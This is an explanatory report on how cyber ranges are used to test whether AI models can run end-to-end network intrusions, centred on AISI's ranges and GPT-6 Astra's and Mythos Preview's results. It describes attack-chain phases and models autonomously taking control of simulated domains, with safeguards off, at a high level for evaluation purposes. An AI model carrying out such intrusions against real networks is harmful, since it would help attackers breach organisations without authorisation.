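# Simulated network intrusions as a test of whether AI helps cyber attackers

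## The basics of attack chains, cyber ranges and AI uplift

A cyber range is an isolated computer network that people build in order to attack it. Governments, companies and universities use ranges to train staff and test equipment. AI evaluators now also place an AI system in a range, give it an objective such as taking control of a protected server, and record how far it gets.

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI, reported that an AI model had for the first time completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder cyber range in every completed run. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) points out, AISI did not measure how much those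 models would help a human attacker. Whether a range result is evidence that AI makes attackers more capable depends on how the evaluators set up the test.

### One intrusion, phase by phase

An attack chain is the sequence of steps from an attacker's first contact with a network to their final objective. A widely used version from the defence company Lockheed Martin has seven stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) adapts these stages for AI testing at Google DeepMind. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, offers a more detailed vocabulary in its ATT&CK catalogue, which it describes as a knowledge base of attackers' behaviour grounded in real-world observations (MITRE, 2026). ATT&CK separates tactics (why an attacker does something) from techniques (the specific method), and only the tactics are needed here.

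Suppose a criminal group wants to steal a database of designs from an engineering firm with a few hundred employees and an ordinary office network.

The group starts with reconnaissance. To plan the attack, it finds out which of the firm's systems can be reached from the internet, who works there and which suppliers the firm uses. It also acquires the servers and accounts it will need, a step that ATT&CK lists separately as resource development. The firm probably won't notice any of this.

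Initial access is the phase in which the group first gets into the network. Suppose it gains control of one employee's laptop. It runs its own software on the laptop (execution), makes sure it can get back in later (persistence) and opens a channel for sending instructions (command and control). This gives the group only a foothold, because the laptop's owner can read some email and a few shared folders but has no access to the design database.

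So the group needs more permissions. In ATT&CK, gaining them is called privilege escalation. CISA, the US government's cyber-defence agency, says attackers can often enter and explore a network with an unprivileged account but need higher permissions to achieve their objectives. Stealing account names and passwords is a separate tactic, credential access, that often serves the same purpose. By now our group has administrator rights on the laptop and the login of someone in the IT department.

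The next step is lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The group works out what is around it (discovery), moves to a file server, looks around again, moves to a machine the IT staff use, and from there reaches the database. Escalation and movement usually alternate, because each new machine provides new information and permissions.

Finally, the group carries out its objective by gathering the designs (collection) and copying them out of the network (exfiltration). Another group might have locked or destroyed the data instead, a tactic MITRE calls impact.

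The remaining two of the 15 tactics in ATT&CK's list for business networks are stealth, which means hiding hostile actions among normal ones, and defense impairment, which means breaking the tools defenders use to see what is happening. Neither has a fixed place in the order, and neither matters much on a network that nobody watches. MITRE created the two by splitting a single tactic, Defense Evasion, in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026). MITRE's October *Updates* also added AI-related techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the catalogue.

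Real attackers skip phases, repeat them and return to earlier ones, so no fixed checklist defines a complete attack. Anyone who claims end-to-end success therefore has to state a starting position and a final objective, and the claim means that a single run completed every phase between them. A test can begin with the attacker already inside the network, which testers call assumed compromise. A run from that starting position may be end-to-end without including initial access.

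### Ranges, and permission to attack them

*Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines ranges as interactive simulations of an organisation's local network, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. They may contain real hardware, virtual machines or both. Students, police and incident handlers train on them, and companies use them to try out new procedures before introducing them.

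Some ranges are large. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* describes a working power-generation system that the training body SANS prepared for NATO's annual Locked Shields exercise. It had close to 70 physical industrial control devices and 100 virtual machines, and 16 teams were to defend it against live attack. AISI's Zero Energy, the range from December 2026, is modelled on the network of an invented firm with commercially sensitive research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design, according to Help Net Security.

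Attacking a range is lawful because its owner authorises the attack. Computer-crime statutes such as the UK's Computer Misuse Act and the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act make it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, so commands that are lawful on a copy of the engineering firm's network would be a crime on the network itself. NIST calls a range a "safe, legal environment". The owner's permission covers only the owner's property, so isolation matters legally as well as practically. AISI ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

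Biology has no equivalent, because nobody can authorise producing and releasing a dangerous pathogen as a test, and the harm would not stay inside the test. Evaluators of biological risk therefore have to test parts of the attack chain rather than the whole.

Some of the pieces are question sets. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares several and rates the Virology Capabilities Test well above the others, because it asks for the practical, unwritten knowledge that laboratory work needs, whereas another set tests hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion". Other pieces are partial laboratory tasks. In the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees with no laboratory experience tried to insert supplied genetic material into *E. coli* bacteria, make the bacteria produce a marker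 peptide and have the product confirmed by chemical analysis. Researchers compared people who had an AI reasoning model with people who had only the internet. The task tests real laboratory skills, but completing it is far from making a weapon.

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks these kinds of evidence from lowest to highest: theoretical argument, tests of the model, laboratory studies with human participants, and actual incidents. Its author estimates that a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a human study large enough to be informative costs millions.

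Cyber evaluators have one advantage in that they can run the whole attack chain and repeat it the next day. But the Los Alamos study includes a comparison between people with AI and people without it, which testing an AI system alone on a range does not provide.

### From quiz questions to whole networks

Since 2023, AISI has moved to increasingly difficult and expensive cyber tests, from probing models in chat, to capture-the-flag challenges, to cyber ranges.

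Knowledge benchmarks, in which a model answers questions about security, are the most basic kind of test. They are easy to run and score. A good result shows that a model can describe an attack, but many people who have never carried one out can do that too.

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the solver must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag", typically a string of text that proves the job is done. In March 2025 Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 unpublished challenges to an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11, including only one of the 12 hard ones. About a year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The two sets of challenges differ, so the scores are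 not directly comparable, but the improvement is clear. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* suggests that CTFs may be approaching saturation, the point at which the best systems solve nearly everything and the test can no longer be used to rank them.

Ranges with several machines are the most difficult level of test. The Last Ones, the range AISI used in April 2026, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours.

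### Why single skills do not add up to an attack

AISI built ranges because even expert-level CTFs "only test specific skills in isolation". A system with all the skills an attack requires may still be unable to carry it out, for several reasons.

Small differences in how reliably a system performs each step, which barely affect a CTF score, become large differences in how often it completes a whole attack. If an attack has 32 steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it completes all 32 in about 19% of runs (0.95 to the power of 32). At 99% per step it completes about 72%, and at 90% about 3%. This calculation is crude because a real attacker can retry a failed step, which raises the odds, and can also lock an account or crash a machine that it needed later, which lowers them.

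Another reason is that the designer of a CTF has already made the important decisions. The solver knows that the target has a weakness and only has to find it. On a network of many machines, most leads go nowhere, and the attacker has to decide which to follow, when to give up, and which information will matter hours later.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, from a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes the failures that result. Models commonly did well at individual tasks such as writing code or analysing a network, yet failed when they had to put the tasks in sequence, follow a branching operation or repair errors of their own making. (Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. On its face the observation points the other way: if a test hides failures, the system will look more dangerous than it is.)

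AISI's April results are consistent with this. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert CTFs but finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 of the 32 steps on average. It failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part before reaching the industrial part.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* states that models can now chain skills and cites a recent case in which a swarm of AI agents sustained an end-to-end intrusion over several days. A high CTF score is still weak evidence that a given model has this ability, even though some models now do. Conversely, a system that cannot finish an attack chain may still be very useful to a human who takes over at the step where it gets stuck.

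### Models, agents and what surrounds them

The AI system that runs on a range consists of a model and the software around it. The model is the trained program, which takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model working in a loop. The model writes a command, other software executes it, and the output goes back to the model, which then writes the next command. The scaffold is the software that runs this loop and gives the model its tools, memory, planning aids or sub-agents.

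*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a typical setup for The Last Ones. The agent ran in a standard ReAct scaffold, which alternates written reasoning with actions. The agent had the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and some other cyber tools. Runs were so long that the scaffold had to condense earlier parts of the record so the agent could continue.

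Evaluators measure a run's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. The token budget is the maximum for one run, in this case up to 100 million. A model that fails within one budget might succeed with a larger one, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100 million limit. The completion rate is the share of runs that reach the final objective.

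Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift from throughput uplift. An example of capability uplift is a beginner who reaches the database at the engineering firm but would never have got past the laptop without AI. Throughput uplift would include a skilled group going from attacking one firm a month to attacking twenty. A range run with no human attacker measures neither form directly, because uplift also depends on what the attacker would have achieved without AI.

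A resolution criterion is the written condition that decides whether a forecasting question is answered yes or no. Without one, people can disagree about the answer to a question such as "Will an AI system complete an end-to-end attack on a hardened range before 2027?", where "hardened" means configured according to good security practice, with no route to the objective deliberately left open. Someone who has read about Zero Energy may say the answer is already yes, while someone who thinks an attack must begin outside the network may say no.

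### Five grounds for challenging a range result

People can dispute a cyber range result on five grounds. Zero Energy is one of the strongest results so far, but it is open to question on every ground except reliability.

- Start and end points: a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep behind an outer layer, although they still had no login credentials. The run ended when they gained administrative control of the research domain, so they did not have to steal or destroy anything.
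- Realism: the network is small, has no real users and uses no cloud identity services, on which most organisations rely.
- Defenders: each machine ran endpoint protection, software that automatically detects or blocks hostile activity, but no person or AI system watched the network and responded.
- Help: AISI gave the models the objective and no further guidance. It also tested them with their safeguards disabled, and it noted that a better scaffold or a human steering the agent could improve the results.
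- Reliability: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that went to completion. Earlier results were patchier. A later version of Mythos Preview, in AISI's tests, solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

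## Where an end-to-end attack begins and ends

A claim of end-to-end success applies only to a specific starting position and final objective. If an evaluator changes either one, the claim changes, even if the model and the network stay the same. A group that starts with control of an employee's laptop at the engineering firm and steals the design database has completed an attack between those two points, but it has not shown that it could have gained control of the laptop.

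An end-to-end attack must run unbroken from start to objective, but the attacker may fail at a step, go back and try something else for as long as its budget lasts. An evaluator breaks the run by changing the state of the attack from outside, for example by supplying a password the attacker failed to find, or by starting the attacker halfway because an earlier attempt got that far. If the scaffold summarizes the agent's earlier work, the run is still unbroken, because everything in the summary comes from the run itself.

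### Averages, best runs and separate tests

Evaluators publish other figures that readers can easily mistake for end-to-end success. One is the average number of steps completed, which measures how far a model gets along the route the range's designers laid out. On a 32-step range, a model that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the rest averages 16 steps. A model that always stops at step 16 has the same average but never completes the attack.

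Another measure is the best run, meaning the furthest any attempt got. If that attempt reached the objective, the attack is possible for the model, at least with luck. To exclude luck on its collections of shorter tasks, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in two or more independent runs. The best run doesn't show how often the model succeeds, which matters a great deal to an attacker with one chance at a network but much less to one who can run the model again.

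Evaluators can also test each phase separately, but each test then starts from conditions that a designer has already set up. Irregular builds its scenarios on attack trees, which set out the conditions that must hold before each step can work. In a full run the attacker has to create those conditions itself, and it may need a login ten steps later that it overlooked early on. Scores on separate phases therefore don't determine how often a model would complete the whole attack. A model that passes each of four phase tests half the time might complete the full chain in half of its runs if the same runs succeed at every phase, in about 6% if success in each phase is independent of the others, or in none.

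### Where the attacker starts

An attacker that starts outside the network with no access has to research the target, acquire servers and accounts, and get in. Only this starting point tests initial access. Many real intrusions begin with an employee's mistake, though, and a range without real users leaves that out.

An attacker that starts inside the network without credentials can send traffic to its machines but has no account on any of them. The test then covers using a network connection to gain a login, but not obtaining that connection. The models on Zero Energy started in roughly this position because of the configuration error.

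An attacker that starts inside with credentials has an ordinary user's account, like a disloyal employee or someone who has stolen an employee's password. A test that starts this way leaves out breaking in and stealing the first login. In one AISI project, a model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data and workloads without those users doing anything. The attack chained five independent steps, and finding it cost less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

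These positions do not form a simple scale of difficulty. When the criminal group took over the laptop at the engineering firm, it also got the employee's permissions, so the break-in put it inside with credentials. A model that starts inside without credentials is better placed than an outsider but worse than many intruders who have just broken in.

The starting position also includes the condition of the network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) uses two exercises in which an earlier intruder has left malware and ways back in. Military exercises often begin like this. An attacker may be able to reuse what it finds, and RAND observed one AI model building on a different model's progress, which saved it time and money. If evaluators do not restore a range between runs, the second run therefore starts from a different position, and perhaps an easier one.

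### Where the attack ends

The choice of end point matters as much as the starting point. The table lists four common end points. A domain, in the second row, is a group of machines and accounts that the same administrators manage together.

| End point | What the attacker must achieve | What the test leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One secret read | Retrieve a particular password, file or flag | Whether the attacker could make use of the secret, and anything beyond it |
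| Control of the domain | Gain administrator rights over the domain | Finding valuable data, copying it out, doing damage |
| Data taken out | Copy specified data to a machine outside the network | Doing damage, and profiting from the data |
| Physical process disrupted | Change how simulated industrial equipment behaves | Whether real equipment and its safety systems would respond in the same way |

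A single test can fit two rows. On Zero Energy, the objective was to control the research domain, and the proof was one secret, a scrambled form of the administrator's password. Help Net Security lists this narrow goal among AISI's caveats. How much it matters depends on whether anyone is watching the network. An administrator can usually open most of the data on a domain's machines, so copying it might add little difficulty if nobody is watching, but moving a large database out of a monitored network may expose the attacker.

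The ATT&CK list gives a rough idea of how much of an attack a test can omit through its choice of start and end points. A test that starts inside the network and ends with control of the domain need not involve six of the 15 tactics: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, collection, exfiltration and impact. If nobody watches the network, stealth and defense impairment hardly matter either, which leaves seven. The count does not measure difficulty, because those seven include privilege escalation and lateral movement, which can take an attacker hours.

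Some evaluators count achievements instead of fixing an end point. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* measures success by the number of machines on which the attacker gains the highest level of permissions. One of its two exercises simulates a technology company with about 20 machines in seven network segments. Without defenders, the AI attacker succeeded in both. This count is useful for comparing attackers, but evaluators still have to choose a number of machines, or name particular ones, before they can call a run complete.

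Evaluators must also decide whether to tell the model when it has reached the end. In the AISI cyber tests that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* draws on, models learned whether they had completed the task but got no feedback on partial progress. A thief who wants the engineering firm's designs gets no confirmation of success and might leave with an outdated copy.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

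The Last Ones, one of AISI's first two ranges, has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four subnets, or sections, of a simulated company network. AISI describes the attack as running from "initial reconnaissance through to full network takeover", but the reconnaissance takes place inside the network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the attack chains on its ranges "begin at the point of initial network access". In ATT&CK, this kind of reconnaissance is classed as discovery. The range leaves out the earlier research on a firm's staff and suppliers.

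AISI's post and a paper by AISI researchers describe the end point of the attack differently. The post refers to network takeover, while *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* gives the objective as taking data out of a protected internal database. An attacker may well do both in the same run, but a reader who had only the post could not tell whether a model that controlled every machine without touching the database had finished the attack.

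In April 2026, the next best model after Mythos Preview was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps to Mythos Preview's 22 and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished in 3 of 10 runs, as often as Mythos Preview in April. In the same post, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later version of the model, finished in 6 of 10. AISI concluded that capability can jump noticeably without a new model release, so a result applies to a particular version of a model, which the model's name alone may not identify.

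In April, Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, the seven-step industrial range, when it got stuck in the office-computing part. A run provides evidence only about the phases it reaches, so only a successful run covers everything from the start to the objective. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. AISI could have tested that ability by starting a run at the boundary between the office network and the industrial equipment, though this would have been a test of a different pair of start and objective.

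Cooling Tower also shows why step counts aren't comparable across ranges. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete the range's seven steps, but it did so in only 3 of 10 runs, half as often as it completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Designers decide how finely to divide an attack, and a single step may take minutes, or no model may complete it for months.

Earlier in 2026, the International AI Safety Report gave a more sceptical assessment, finding that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" on their own (quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*). The report described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation and failed to recover from simple errors. It also distinguished executing an attack from assisting with one, which AI systems could already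 do at several stages.

Within months, the results on The Last Ones had made part of that finding out of date. The newer checkpoint completed the long sequence of 32 steps without human help in more than half of its attempts. But the finding was about real-world attacks, and AISI's results come from small networks without defenders, where the model already had access.

### Whether a run that starts inside is end-to-end

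AISI calls the attacks on these ranges end-to-end. This fits the definition above because AISI states where the chains begin. It is harder to say whether someone who hears only that an AI system carried out an end-to-end attack would get a fair picture.

The main argument in its favour is that attackers can skip the first phase by buying access. Criminals known as initial access brokers break into networks and sell the access to others, who then steal the data or lock it and demand a ransom. The buyers start inside the network, yet nobody would call their attacks incomplete.

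The argument gets stronger if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is. If a crude attempt at entry works against one firm in a hundred, an attacker who tries a thousand firms can expect about ten footholds. After that, the slow, skilled work inside each network limits the attacker, and a range such as The Last Ones tests that work.

However, access is for sale only if somebody has already obtained it. A group that wants the designs of one particular engineering firm cannot count on finding access to that firm for sale, and the better the firm protects its outer systems, the less likely such a sale is. The access on offer may also differ from the range's starting position. One employee's email login, for instance, gives an attacker much less access than a machine connected to the internal network.

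AISI also lists initial access, the first phase, among the things an attacker would still have to manage, in a discussion of Zero Energy that Mathur quotes. According to Help Net Security, the National Cyber Security Centre responded to the same result by advising, among other things, cutting unnecessary exposure to the internet and putting systems behind identity checks or a company's private network. A firm that did all this would be harder to break into, but a test that starts inside the network would not measure most of the improvement.

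There is therefore a good case for calling such runs end-to-end when the attacker would accept any victim, but a weak one when the attacker has chosen a specific target. "End-to-end from inside the network" is accurate in both cases. Mathur reports that AISI intends to test the next version of Zero Energy from both outside and inside the network. Comparing the two completion rates would show how much the starting position matters when the rest of the network is the same.

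### What 22 of 32 steps is worth

Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps across ten runs in April, six more than Claude Opus 4.6, but most of that lead came from the three runs it completed. Ten runs at an average of 22 make about 220 steps. The three completed runs account for 96 of them, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or roughly 18 each. That is only about two steps more than the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which never finished a run.

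An attacker who wanted only the contents of the final database would have gained nothing from the seven unfinished runs, but attackers can often use what they pick up on the way. If the group at the engineering firm stalls one move short of the database, it may still have an IT employee's login and a file server full of documents, and it could sell its access to someone else. If it stalls on the first laptop, it has only some email and a few shared folders. It is hard to judge what an attacker gained from an unfinished run without knowing which machines, accounts and data it controlled when the run stopped. The named milestones on AISI's charts are more helpful for this than the number of steps.

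Another person or model can also continue from where a run stopped, as happened in RAND's tests when one model built on another's progress. Two partial runs could therefore lead to a theft that neither would have achieved alone, even though neither would count as an end-to-end success.

How useful a stalled model is to a human partner depends on why it stalled. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped advancing. AISI points out that a progress curve like this does not show whether a model lacks the technical skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A model that lacks the skill would need a specialist to get it past that step, but a less skilled person might be able to keep a model on course if its only problem is sustaining the plan.

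An unfinished attack on a real firm can also leave the attacker worse off, because it may alert staff, who then close the way in. A failed run on The Last Ones uses only tokens. Completing 22 of 32 steps therefore should not be read as 69% of a successful attack.

Partial credit is more useful than completion rates for comparing models, because every model that cannot finish a range has a completion rate of zero. Before April 2026, completion rates on The Last Ones could not separate strong models from weak ones, but the average number of steps completed could. AISI used these averages to estimate how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI regards this as weaker evidence than its comparison on short tasks, because it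 has many short tasks but few ranges.

A rising average may also give some warning that a model will soon finish. But evaluators can count steps only if they know the route in advance. The weaknesses in The Last Ones form a planned sequence, so evaluators can compare every run with the same list of steps. Zero Energy has no planted path, so it has no such list. Its evaluators could still record which machines or accounts a model controlled when it stopped, but they would have to judge how close each one was to the objective.

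## How realistic the simulated network is

A completed run is evidence about real companies only to the extent that the simulated network resembles theirs. A simulated network can differ from a real one in ways that make an attack easier or harder. Critics often call these networks unrealistic without saying which kind of difference they mean, and that criticism alone gives no reason to think the result overstates the danger.

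The table splits realism into eight parts and gives the likely effect on an attacker when a range lacks each of them.

| What the range lacks | Attacker's task becomes | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A planted path | Harder | Nothing guarantees that any route to the objective exists |
| Many machines of different kinds | Mostly harder | There are fewer places where somebody may have made a mistake, though also fewer to search |
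| Recent security updates | Easier | Flaws that the supplier has since fixed remain open |
| Strict security settings | Easier | Accounts and machines can do more than their work requires |
| Cloud identity services | Unclear | The attacker faces one barrier fewer but also has one target fewer |
| Real users | Harder | The attacker has nobody to deceive and no careless habits to exploit |
| Background traffic | Harder, if anybody is watching | Hostile activity stands out on a quiet network |
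| Legacy systems | Harder | Old equipment often cannot run current protections |

Five of the eight omissions tend to make the attacker's job harder. Adding careless employees and twenty-year-old servers to a well-configured range would make it more lifelike and probably easier to break into.

A test on a real network gives some idea of how much this ordinary untidiness helps an attacker. A red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, to find weaknesses. One from CISA got into an organisation through a web server that lacked a security update and took over the whole section of the network around it. It could get no further from there because it had no credentials for the Windows part of the network. In a parallel effort, the team deceived employees with phishing messages, which got it directly into the Windows part, where it found unsecured administrator credentials. These let it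 move freely and take control of the domain. On a range with no missed update, no employees and no unsecured credentials, the same team would have needed another way forward at each of these points.

The effect of the network's size is harder to judge. Each extra machine is another place where the defenders may have made a mistake, which helps the attacker. But finding one database among 5,000 machines also requires keeping track of far more than finding it among 20, and evaluators have often found that AI systems lose track of long operations. A small simulated network might therefore overstate a model's ability, even though it offers fewer openings.

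Cloud identity services are the other uncertain case. A company that uses one relies on an outside supplier, usually with a large security staff, to check logins, so it no longer runs some of the servers that an intruder would normally attack. But a single stolen login may then give the intruder access to an employee's email, documents and remote access. Whether an attack succeeds or fails on a range without these services is therefore weak evidence about a company that depends on them.

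### Planted paths

Most ranges contain a route to the objective that the designers put there. SpecterOps, which builds ranges for governments and AI developers, advertises environments with "known completion paths". Its sales page, *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations*, describes the scenarios as "greatest hits", attack paths that its staff have used against real clients. This method has two advantages. The evaluators know that the range is solvable, so a failure is evidence about the model, and the weaknesses are of a kind that real companies have.

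Planting a path guarantees that a persistent attacker can find a way to the target. A criminal group inside a real engineering firm has no such guarantee, and may spend a week on a network that has no route to the design database. Choosing routes from past successes also leaves out the clients whose networks withstood attack. The simulated network can therefore be easier to attack than a real one, even if each step of the planted path is realistic.

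Without a planted path, success is more impressive because the model has found something the designers did not know about. Failure, however, is harder to interpret. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, it would have recorded only failures and could not have said whether the model was too weak or the network had no way through. The two Astra models succeeded, which showed that there was a way through.

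"No planted path" means only that the designers didn't intend to leave a route through the network. They may still have left one by accident, and it could be easy or very obscure, so two ranges that fit the description could differ greatly in difficulty. Judging how hard such a range is requires looking at how the builders secured it and who checked their work.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

In April 2026, after Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones, a weakly defended network, AISI acknowledged that its ranges were easier targets than many real networks because they lacked common security features. It planned to simulate hardened and defended environments next, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Zero Energy is hardened, but no team defends it.

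AISI and SpecterOps took five months to design, build and secure the simulated network. The invented research company has three separate forests, for its corporate side, its management, and its research and development. A forest is the top-level unit in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's Windows accounts and machines, and it contains one or more domains. An administrator of one forest has no automatic rights in another. If the engineering firm had arranged its network like this and kept its designs in their own forest, the login that the criminal group stole from the IT department would have given the group access to the office machines but not to the designs.

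Help Net Security lists other defences besides endpoint protection. Employees log in through one central system. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation to keep their credentials off ordinary machines. The network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, so an intruder on one machine cannot easily read or forge what others send.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the objective, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

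To prove that they controlled the research domain, the models had to recover the administrator's scrambled password. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* describes it as also being a reusable credential, so whoever holds it can act as the administrator.

### What the models did

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The model's 12 successful runs had median values of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successful runs had a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short its twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed every run.

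The "five hours" in several headlines refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Even so, AISI had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote. AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber capability repeatedly during the year, and they were still too low. Building the range took five months, about as long as the gap between Mythos Preview's completion of The Last Ones and the release of GPT-6 Astra, so at that pace a new range can be out of date by the time it is ready.

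AISI also reported behaviour that it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about how a protected service worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools when they had no suitable ones. The work drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. In a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls this "original and experimental security research" and suggests that the models may be better than their predecessors at solving problems on their own.

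The range may also partly explain why this behaviour was new. A range with a planted path gives a model little reason to do original research, because the model can succeed by finding a known weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, with far weaker results, which is evidence that the models matter too. Running the Astra models on an older range and looking for the same behaviour would help to separate the two explanations.

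Whatever its cause, the behaviour matters for judging realism. A model that can only recognise familiar weaknesses will do well only on ranges and company networks that contain them. Success is more likely to carry over to a different network if the model can study an unfamiliar system and find a way through, because it then depends less on what the range's designers included.

### Whether Zero Energy was hardened

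AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. OpenAI's definition of its Critical level of cyber capability includes attacks on "hardened targets", so it matters how well protected the network is. The lack of cloud services, the small size and the narrow objective limit how far AISI's result extends to other networks and goals, but a small network in a single building can be as well protected as any. Three of AISI's other caveats concern the protection itself.

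The most serious is the configuration error in the range's router. It let the models go directly to the internal services without first taking over outward-facing machines. Those services included the domain controllers, the servers that check logins for a domain. According to Diario TI, AISI's own review had missed the error. The error removed a layer of Zero Energy's defences, and the runs cannot show whether the models would have got through it. The models did defeat a hardened interior, since the inner protections were still in place and the models had no login.

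The error also makes Zero Energy more like a real network. Specialists spent five months on a small network designed to be secure, and they left a hole they did not know about. A company with thousands of machines and a busy IT department presumably has several such holes.

AISI also switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps login secrets in an isolated part of each machine, and the wider set of protections it belongs to, because they did not work well with the range's layers of virtual machines. An organisation that follows good practice would want these protections on, and stolen login secrets are among the most useful things an intruder can find. The results don't show how much Credential Guard would have slowed the models, or whether it would have stopped them.

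The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so they were at least ten weeks behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in their connected systems within hours. How much this delay helped the models depends partly on how old the installed updates were. If they dated from August, the missing updates fixed flaws that suppliers mostly announced in September or later. GPT-6 Astra came out in September and had no internet access during the test, so it could hardly have read about those flaws and would have had to discover them itself. If the installed updates were much older, the models may have read about flaws that a careful company would already have fixed.

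It is fair to call the design, and most of the network that the models attacked, "hardened", but the network was not fully hardened. The distinction matters because Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reached a more cautious conclusion about one of the same models. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but that its capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

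The two findings can both be correct. Irregular may use a stricter definition of "hardened". An attacker could also compromise a network through the way its products are connected or configured, even if every important product withstands direct attack. Either way, the Zero Energy result does not establish that GPT-6 Astra can defeat hardened targets in general.

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable in that the models might do better with a larger budget or a better scaffold. But the router error, the missing Windows protection and the old updates all made the task easier than AISI intended. Correcting them could lower the completion rate, so the findings are not a floor for a properly finished version of the range.

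### From the range to real companies

Getting from "the models solved a hardened range" to "the models could compromise real companies" takes four premises.

1. The models solved Zero Energy by their own ability.
2. Some real companies have networks that are no better protected than Zero Energy was during the test.
3. Nothing that Zero Energy left out would reliably stop the models on those networks.
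4. People who want to attack those companies can get the models to do it.

There is little reason to doubt that the models solved the range themselves. AISI gave them no hints, and luck is unlikely to explain 23 successful runs on a network without a planted path. The router error changes what they solved, but it does not mean they had help.

The premise about real companies' protection also has good support. In its annual report for the year to August 2026, the NCSC blames "years of technical debt" (old systems and shortcuts that an organisation has put off fixing) and a failure to put even basic protections in place, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The report describes energy companies with equipment that was never meant to be connected to the internet. Similarly, in the US, CISA (2025) and the Coast Guard searched for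 intruders at a critical infrastructure organisation and published a list of basic practices that needed improvement. In a separate advisory on the top ten misconfigurations that government security teams encounter, CISA and the National Security Agency still had to ask software makers to stop using default passwords.

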